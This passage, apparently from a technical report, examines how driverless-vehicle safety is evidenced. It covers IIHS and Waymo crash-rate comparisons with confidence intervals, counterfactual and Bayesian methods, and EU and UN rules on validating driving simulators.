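In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit funded by car insurers, released a comparison as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which US regulators require from companies with automated vehicles. In those years the companies had to report any physical contact, and one reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers in California and Texas generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes at least $1,000 of damage, and more than half of all US crashes go unreported.

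Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 reports to 977 incidents. Teoh and colleagues then discarded 241 that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, occurred while a person was driving, or had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them with no human driver in the car. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the team could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

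The human figures come from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. They exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Both the human and Waymo figures count each vehicle involved in a crash, which avoids the mismatch in the Michigan team's comparison between Autoware and human drivers.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval then runs from the average at which 64 or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance (49.3) to the average at which 64 or fewer would (81.7). Dividing by the mileage gives 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles. The same calculation for each city gives much wider intervals:

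| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 (0.99–1.64) | 4.06 |

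Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could be far below the human rate or several times higher.

The overall human rate also weights the cities wrongly for this comparison. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there, as importance weighting would, lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84. Waymo's rate is then 67% lower than the human rate instead of 68%, so the different mix of cities barely affects the result.

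The choice of incidents to count has a much larger effect. If Teoh and colleagues had counted only the 25 driverless crashes they were sure a person would report, the rate would have been 0.50 per million miles. Counting all 372 driverless crashes in their sample would have raised it to about 7.4, well above the human figure. The Poisson interval does not cover this uncertainty. To check their coding, they looked for signs of police involvement in the original reports and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. The coding therefore matches real reporting fairly well, and including every "maybe" makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

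San Francisco shows how much the human benchmark can matter. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller gap there. The mileage estimates are also uncertain. The area's human crash rate fell by a quarter between 2023 and 2024, mainly because official mileage rose by 29%, which Teoh and colleagues suspect reflects a data error or a change in state reporting. Their benchmark also covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city.

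Waymo's public safety data page uses a different benchmark, which gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most and adjusts for unreported injury crashes. The resulting human rate in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains about 40% of that difference. Waymo's cars have about 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers according to the IIHS figures and 90% fewer according to Waymo's, which also cover later years.

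### Which crash severities the mileage can resolve

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million through March, so the fleet added about 50 million miles in three months. The company's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles.

The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages, except for the fatal crash count, which is based on the human rate in the IIHS study.

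| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Death | About 6 | Not published separately |

The first three differences are far too large to be chance. The serious-injury rate is still imprecise, because three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. Waymo very likely has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

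Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, meaning its cars had none. At the human rate, they would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so having none there is strong evidence that they are safer. In Atlanta they would have had only about two, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

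Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatality rates. About six fatal crashes would be expected at the human rate, so Waymo could claim a lower rate with 95% confidence only if it had at most one. The six is a rough benchmark because it comes from earlier years and assumes a different mix of cities. The 50 million miles in the IIHS study included no fatal crash, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance, so the study provides little evidence about fatality rates.

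Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in 2025, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports reductions of 85% in suspected serious injuries, 96% in intersection crashes and 92% in pedestrian crashes. Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re analyzed 25 million miles and found that the fleet had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

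Empty cars also lower the injury rate without making a collision less likely, because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo vehicles were empty when they crashed. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

### Checking a simulated forecast against the road

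A crash record can test a simulator if the developer publishes a predicted crash rate before deployment. Waymo's data page describes the road results as a retrospective validation of the company's process for deciding that its software is ready. The page compares those results with human crash rates but gives no rate predicted in simulation, so it doesn't show how accurate such a prediction would have been.

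Waymo (2023) presented simulated and road evidence together after its first million driverless miles. It reported two collisions of the kind drivers normally report to the police, and cited its reconstructions of fatal crashes and its collision-avoidance tests as further evidence of safety. Those studies measure how often the software avoids a collision in chosen situations, so they do not predict a rate per mile. Two collisions would also be a weak test of any prediction, because they are compatible with true rates between 0.24 and 7.2 per million miles.

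The test becomes stricter as a fleet drives more miles. Suppose a developer predicts 0.3 airbag crashes per million miles. If the prediction is correct, the fleet has a 95% chance of having between 0 and 7 such crashes in its first 10 million miles, so a true rate twice as high would usually go unnoticed. After 100 million miles the range is 20 to 41, and a fleet with double the predicted rate would almost certainly fall outside it. Waymo's three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles are consistent with a prediction of either 1.5 or 6 such crashes over that distance.

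The prediction and the crash record must also cover the same events. In 54 of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo vehicle was not the main cause. In 28 it was standing still, and in 13 two-vehicle crashes the other vehicle hit it from behind. A perfectly accurate simulation that counts only collisions caused by the driving software should therefore predict no more than about 0.2 crashes per million miles. A simulation could predict the full rate of 1.28 only if its simulated drivers of other vehicles hit stationary cars as often as real drivers do.

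A developer who wants a fair test should therefore write down the prediction, the definition of a crash, the software version and the operational design domain before the fleet starts driving. If the developer later adjusts the simulator to match the crash record, that record can no longer serve as an independent check, as happened with the Michigan team's simulated traffic.

### Replaying human crashes with different software

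Counterfactual simulation starts from real crashes involving human drivers. An analyst reconstructs how the vehicles moved, replaces one driver with the autonomous driving software, and reruns the scene to see whether the collision still occurs.

Waymo's researchers applied this method in 2021 to fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where the company operated. Waymo reports that the simulated vehicle avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

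The two figures measure different things. Many drivers start a fatal crash by speeding, drinking or not looking at the road, and software that does none of these things avoids the crash mostly by never creating the conflict. The responder's result is a better test of collision avoidance, because the other vehicle still makes its original mistake. Waymo later compared its software's ability to avoid collisions with a model of an unimpaired human who watches the conflict develop. That is a higher standard than the average for all drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted.

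A high avoidance rate still doesn't give a crash rate. Let h be the human crash rate, a the share of those crashes that the software would avoid, and v the rate of crashes that the software has where a human would not. The software's crash rate is then:

h · (1 − a) + v

Counterfactual simulation estimates a but gives no information about v. For example, human drivers might meet 10,000 dangerous situations and crash in 10 of them. If the software avoids 82% of those crashes, about 2 remain. If it also crashes in 0.2% of the 9,990 situations that humans handled safely, that adds about 20, for a total of 22, more than twice the human number. The analyst would not see this, because the reconstructions include only the 10 situations in which a human crashed.

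Harm can also continue past the point where a simulation stops. In 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car hit and then dragged her, probably causing further injuries. A replay that ends when the Cruise car hits her would record a collision the car failed to avoid, but not the dragging.

A fleet's crash record includes both parts of the formula, so it can set an upper limit on v. The upper confidence limit on Waymo's serious-crash rate is about 15% of the human rate. New kinds of serious crash could therefore have added at most about that much in its driving so far, even if its software had avoided every crash that a human would have had. Counterfactual simulation alone could not have provided that limit before deployment.

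### Crashes in ordinary conditions

More than 90% of the autonomous vehicle crashes in a 2024 *Nature Communications* study by Abdel-Aty and Ding occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* uses this result to challenge the assumption, common among developers, that the remaining failures lie in rare and extreme situations.

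Similarly, in the IIHS data, 62 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes happened on dry roads, and 31 happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less. Human drivers had 94% of their crashes on dry roads. These cities are dry most of the time, so the figures do not show that dry roads are especially dangerous for autonomous vehicles.

If ordinary conditions made up 98% of driving and 90% of crashes, the crash rate per mile would be about 5.4 times higher in unusual conditions than in ordinary ones. Unusual conditions would be harder, but a test set made up only of them would leave out the conditions in which 90% of crashes happened. Fixing every fault it revealed might prevent only the other 10%.

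Testing in unusual conditions is still an efficient way to find faults. But in the toy domain, ordinary scenarios accounted for nearly all of the uncertainty about the road failure rate, so developers have to test those as well.

Testers must also decide what "ordinary" means. A dry, straight road with light traffic is ordinary by most definitions, but a low sun or an oddly shaped trailer may still confuse the perception software. If this causes a crash, a database that records only weather, lighting and road type would list it under normal conditions. Crashes listed this way are evidence against choosing tests by those categories alone, but they don't prove that nothing unusual preceded the crashes.

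### Adding failure-free miles to a partial prior

Bayesian inference lets an assessor use simulation before the fleet has driven far enough for road data alone to prove its safety. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with road data. A standard analysis needs a complete prior, and different priors can give very different answers when failures are rare.

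Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the assessor states the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result after updating.

Suppose an assessor believes with probability φ that the vehicle's fatality rate is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a less strict limit p. The least favourable prior puts a probability of φ at exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n miles without a death, the probability that the rate is within the limit is at least:

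φe^(−εn) / [φe^(−εn) + (1 − φ)e^(−pn)]

If an assessor is 90% confident, before seeing any mileage, that a vehicle's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, then 100 million miles without a death raise the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than the human one to at least 96%. About 76 million miles are enough for 95% confidence, compared with the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. The two 95% figures are not equivalent, because only the Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this vehicle.

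The saving depends heavily on φ:

| Prior probability that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 50% | 300 million |

An assessor who starts at 95% needs no road miles, because the prior already gives the required confidence. One who starts at 50% needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated, because the least favourable prior puts the other half of the probability just above the limit, where road data take longest to rule it out. The requirement also depends on ε. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the rate is at most half the human one, it rises from 76 million miles to 137 million.

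A death changes the result far more than additional miles without a death do. The stated belief allows for a fatality rate of exactly zero, which a single death rules out. In the least favourable case, all of the probability φ was assigned to a rate of zero, so the assessor's confidence in the limit falls to zero. To avoid this, the assessor must also commit to a minimum rate. With a minimum of one death per 10 billion miles, one death in the first 100 million miles would reduce the guaranteed confidence from 96% to 20%.

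Simulation could supply the prior belief, but the developer would have to justify φ. Even if the simulated fatality rate is certainly below ε, the assessor must judge how likely it is that the simulator represents the traffic correctly and does not miss enough deaths to put the real rate above ε. If the assessor puts that probability at 90%, this evidence supports a φ of 90%, and another billion simulated miles will not raise it. Paired tests can help, but 30 clean repeats still allow a false-pass rate of up to 9.5%, far too high to support a claim about one death in a billion miles. Most of the 90% would have to come from evidence about the simulator's physical models and from expert judgement.

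Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable priors for autonomous vehicles and turning them into beliefs about a failure rate is still an open problem. Reporting the result for several values of φ, as in the table, would at least let readers see how much of the conclusion comes from the road data. The assessor must also keep the simulation evidence behind the prior separate from the road data used to update it. If engineers tuned the simulator with the first 50 million road miles, using those miles again to update the prior would count them twice.

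### New software and new cities

The Poisson interval and the Bayesian update both assume a constant failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold when developers update the software or conditions change. Waymo's published rates combine all of its software releases. The company argues that combining them shows how its service has affected safety overall, and that recent miles count most because the fleet has grown so fast. It relies on a separate safety assessment for each new release.

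Analyzing each software release separately would leave too little data on the rarest outcomes. At about 50 million miles a quarter, a developer that updated its software every month would have about 17 million miles per version. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, which is enough for a useful comparison. They would have only 3.6 serious-injury crashes, so a version would need to have none to show that it was better. They would have 0.4 fatal crashes, which is too few to show anything.

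Even an apparently large improvement can be hard to confirm. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. If the true rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur about 17% of the time. The mix of cities also changed between the two years, so the fall alone would not show that the software had improved.

An assessor can apply evidence from an old version to a new one by judging how likely the new one is to be no worse. Suppose there is a 95% probability that the old version meets the limit and a 90% probability that the new one is no worse. Without further assumptions, the probability that the new version meets the limit is at least 95% + 90% − 100%, or 85%. After five updates with the same 90% probability, this minimum falls to 45%, unless evidence from new road miles raises it. If the assessor were 99% sure about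 each update, the minimum would be 90%. Simulation suits this comparison because testers can run both versions through the same scenarios, and many of the simulator's errors will affect them equally. The comparison can still miss a fault in the new version that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

A new city changes the mix of scenarios, even when the software stays the same. Waymo (2025) initially left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because it had driven too few miles there. The published results now cover five areas, including Atlanta. Waymo's injury-crash rate has varied less between cities than its human benchmark. The fleet's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71.

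If the next city were drawn at random from the same kind of places, the five rates would give a 95% prediction interval of about 0.2 to 1.1 injury crashes per million miles, all below the lowest human benchmark. But Waymo chose these cities, and none of them has much snow. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply where Waymo has not yet driven. The developer would have to show that the vehicle can handle ice before using a crash rate from Phoenix as evidence for a city with icy winters.

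## What regulators and standards require of simulated evidence

A driverless vehicle needs approval before it can enter service in the European Union, so the authorities have to judge simulated evidence before there is a crash record to check it against. They examine how the manufacturer built, tested and used the simulator and decide whether it is good enough for its stated purpose, but they don't ask for an upper confidence bound on its error.

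### The EU's credibility assessment

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety argument, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or in traffic. They must compare the simulated results with physical tests, and simulation can't replace the physical tests that the regulation lists.

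In one of those tests, another car cuts in. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is at least:

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β the vehicle's maximum braking, ρ the delay before it starts to brake, and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car, the regulation assumes that β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the limit is 1.64 seconds. As in the Michigan competency test, a pass shows that the vehicle can handle a given cut-in but gives no failure rate.

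The regulation calls the check on the simulator a credibility assessment. It closely follows one that UN experts drafted for the New Assessment/Test Method, a framework from 2021 for validating automated driving. The manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" on the following subjects:

| Subject | What the manufacturer must document | Example of an error this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Every release of the simulator, and which release produced which results | Results from an outdated version |
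| Staff | Training and experience of the people who validate and use the simulator | Use in conditions where nobody has validated it |
| Scope | Assumptions, known limitations and the accuracy that the tests require | A camera model without glare |
| Data | Recordings used to calibrate and validate the models, and their quality | Tyre data from dry roads only |
| Verification | Checks for coding faults, numerical errors and sensitivity to inputs | A collision that disappears with a shorter time step |
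| Validation | Comparison with physical tests, and the uncertainty of the results | Simulated brakes that engage too early |

Whether a tool needs the full assessment depends on how much harm an error could cause and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. If the simulator includes random variation, the manufacturer must report its variance and be able to repeat any run exactly. Exact repeats help engineers diagnose a failure, but estimating its probability still takes many runs with the variation switched on.

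### Who sets the limit on disagreement

Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses which measurements to compare between simulation and physical tests, sets a threshold for how closely they must agree, explains why that threshold is acceptable, and shows that the simulator meets it. The regulation sets no numerical limit on disagreement and no minimum number of physical tests for the comparison. The approval authority then assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests.

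The regulation suggests measurements such as detection rates, positions, speeds, time to collision and the moment of braking. It doesn't mention agreement between simulated and real pass/fail verdicts, although a manufacturer could add that. A simulator could therefore meet every threshold without anyone having measured its false-pass rate. In the NVIDIA experiment, for example, simulated distances correlated almost perfectly with real ones but could be wrong by enough to turn a collision into a near-miss.

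The rules on uncertainty come closest to requiring a numerical estimate of the reality gap. The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, calculate its combined effect on the results, and add safety margins where necessary. For example, if late braking could make the real stopping distance 2 metres longer than the simulated one, the manufacturer could count a simulated test as a pass only if the vehicle stopped with at least 2 metres to spare. These margins protect only against errors that the manufacturer has thought to include.

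The regulation also calls for dedicated validation scenarios, but it does not expressly forbid manufacturers from validating a model on its calibration data. An assessor would have to notice this reuse from the handbook. The Michigan team's match with crash statistics shows how impressive such a comparison can look. The European Commission (2025) has published guidance on interpreting the regulation, and a document from its Joint Research Centre includes a technical appendix on credibility assessment.

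### One death per 10 million hours

A footnote in the regulation suggests that an "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" for the vehicle's overall safety when a manufacturer brings a system to market. The figure comes from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. It is not a legal limit, and a manufacturer may use another measure or method that demonstrates an absence of unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed rules for automated parking but left the footnote and the credibility assessment unchanged.

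By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the criterion would take:

ln 20 / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours without a death

At an average of 25 miles per hour, 30 million hours of driving is 750 million miles. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would be about 11 million hours at the same speed. Most driverless vehicles in the EU fall under a small-series scheme that limits registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type per year. A manufacturer that registered 1,500 vehicles and ran them day and night would need 2.3 years to reach 30 million hours, and it would need approval before it could start.

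Even 30 million hours may not be enough, because the criterion is defined in terms of deaths, and deaths in the same crash are not the independent events that the formula assumes. If a fatal bus crash kills two people on average, the manufacturer would need 60 million hours without a fatal crash.

A manufacturer can avoid most of these hours by dividing the permitted risk among scenario types, as Myers and Saigol do. Suppose it allows a tenth of the total, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, for pedestrians who step out in front of the vehicle. If this happens once every 100 hours and one collision in 20 is fatal, the highest acceptable collision probability per encounter is:

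10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.00002, or one in 50,000

The rule of three then requires 150,000 independent simulated encounters without a collision. If each lasts 10 seconds, that is about 420 hours of simulated driving. Simulation takes less time because it skips the 15 million hours of ordinary traffic in which 150,000 such encounters would occur.

If the manufacturer does the same for ten scenario types, each of the ten bounds must hold with 99.5% confidence to guarantee 95% confidence in their sum. This raises the number of clean runs needed to about 265,000 for a type with the same exposure and severity. The calculation also assumes that the ten types include every way the vehicle could kill someone.

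Road experience can supplement the simulations. Reaching 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the EU criterion would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. Under the conservative Bayesian method, 8.3 million hours would be enough if the assessor was already 90% confident that the rate was no higher than 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, but the manufacturer would still have to justify that initial 90%.

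The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Suppose human drivers have nine rear-end crashes and one roundabout crash per million miles, and a driverless vehicle has three rear-end crashes and two roundabout crashes. The driverless vehicle has half as many crashes in total, but it would fail the requirement for individual scenarios because it crashes twice as often at roundabouts.

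### The new UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

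Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) and other reports announced its adoption after the vote on 24 June. According to a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object by the end of January 2027. It would take effect on the date of its adoption.

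Both sets of rules leave more to judgement than a conventional vehicle standard does. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

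GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a late change to the Global Technical Regulation that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The change also clarifies that the detailed rules for confirmatory track tests apply when an assessor conducts or requires such tests. This suggests that the track tests may not always be compulsory, whereas the EU regulation requires its physical tests wherever they are relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain.

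Neither the United States nor China belongs to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 will not apply in either country. Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that both countries helped lead the work on the Global Technical Regulation. However, that regulation's simulation requirements bind manufacturers in a country only once the country writes them into its own rules. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so no federal authority normally approves a simulator before a vehicle goes on sale. National versions may also go further than the UN text. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a delegate at one UN meeting described a national regulation that builds on the draft with more detailed provisions.

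### How a safety case combines the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The UN rules use safety cases instead of a single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the components of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence.

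*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* notes that two voluntary standards cover parts of this work. ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based testing that targets hazards arising without a component failure, such as a camera system mistaking a shadow for a kerb. UL 4600 provides methods for assessing the complete safety case. Neither sets a maximum crash rate, so a manufacturer that follows both still has to choose and justify its own limit.

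For the pedestrian example, a safety case might contain the following claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What the assessor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out once every 100 hours | Road recordings | Whether the recordings represent the area where the vehicle will operate |
| The simulated vehicle hits at most one in 50,000 | 150,000 clean simulated runs | Whether the runs follow real-world frequencies |
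| The real vehicle does no worse | Track tests and the simulation handbook | Whether agreement in a few tests extends to the rest |
| At most one collision in 20 is fatal | Impact speeds and injury records | Whether the injury records fit the vehicle's shape and the people it hits |
| The manufacturer will detect a serious error | Monitoring in service | How many people could be hurt first |

All five claims have to be true. If an assessor is 95% sure of each, the probability that all are true could be as low as 75%.

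The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report serious collisions without delay and to send a broader report every year. The annual report must show that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before approval. It could be used to compare the manufacturer's forecast with its road record, which Waymo's published data do not allow, but only if the manufacturer had given a numerical forecast. Road data can contradict a prediction of two injury crashes per million miles much more easily than a statement that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

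Monitoring is also slow to reveal moderate errors. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day would cover about 6.6 million hours a year. At the EU's indicative rate, it would have 0.7 deaths a year on average. At twice that rate it would have 1.3, with a 27% chance of none, so the difference could easily go unnoticed after a year. At ten times the rate it would have 6.6 deaths, and the manufacturer would discover the error only after several people had died.

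### What judgement adds and what it can hide

The third claim in the table shows why regulators rely on judgement. The manufacturer would need 150,000 track tests without a failure to show, by repetition alone, that no more than one in 50,000 simulated passes would be a failure on the track.

Engineers can learn more from each test if they understand the mechanism. Suppose that in 30 braking tests, the real car stops within about 0.3 metres of the simulated stopping point. Treated only as pass/fail results, the tests are consistent with a false-pass rate of up to 9.5%. But if the simulated car stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian, the braking error would have to be more than six times its typical size to cause a collision. Engineers also know that a car whose brakes work normally at 30 and 50 kilometres per hour is unlikely to behave very differently at 40.

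The same reasoning is much weaker for perception and decision-making, so an assessor may have little reason to trust the simulator's cameras even when the evidence for its brakes is good. Perception and decision-making were the source of the modular small car's false passes and Autoware's inconsistent braking in the Michigan tests.

Document checks can also catch errors that no number of simulated runs would reveal. The EU handbook must link each result to the simulator version that produced it. A similar record for the driving software would have shown which version of Autoware the Michigan crash estimate applies to.

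Liu and colleagues object to assessments that use only predetermined scenarios. They argue that driving systems based on deep learning can behave unpredictably even in routine traffic, so an assessor needs an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate. They regard ISO 34502 and UL 4600 as insufficient because these standards focus on the vehicle's own functions instead of its interactions with other traffic. Their alternative also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide whether the simulated traffic represents P.

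A simulator can also count as validated without evidence that its pass/fail results are correct. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 94% of the studies reported some form of validation or measurement, but very few reported how often the vehicle passed or failed. If a manufacturer's handbook also omits these rates, an assessor may approve a simulator with accurate images and vehicle movements but an unknown false-pass rate.

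Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer keeps the detailed safety analysis and must open it to the approval authority but not to the public, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing problems in it. The authority spot-checks the manufacturer's argument and may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, an official of the FIA, the international motoring federation, cautions against treating the UN rules as "the definitive validation" of the technology.

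An EU assessor could expose the gap under current law. The manufacturer already has to justify its tolerance for disagreement, so the assessor could ask how many simulated passes it repeated physically, how it chose them, how many failed, and what upper bound on the failure rate follows. If it repeated 30 chosen at random and none failed, the bound would be 9.5%, which would show how much of the safety case depends on engineering knowledge. Amendments to the UN rules could make this disclosure compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group plans at least two rounds, with final proposals due by January 2029.
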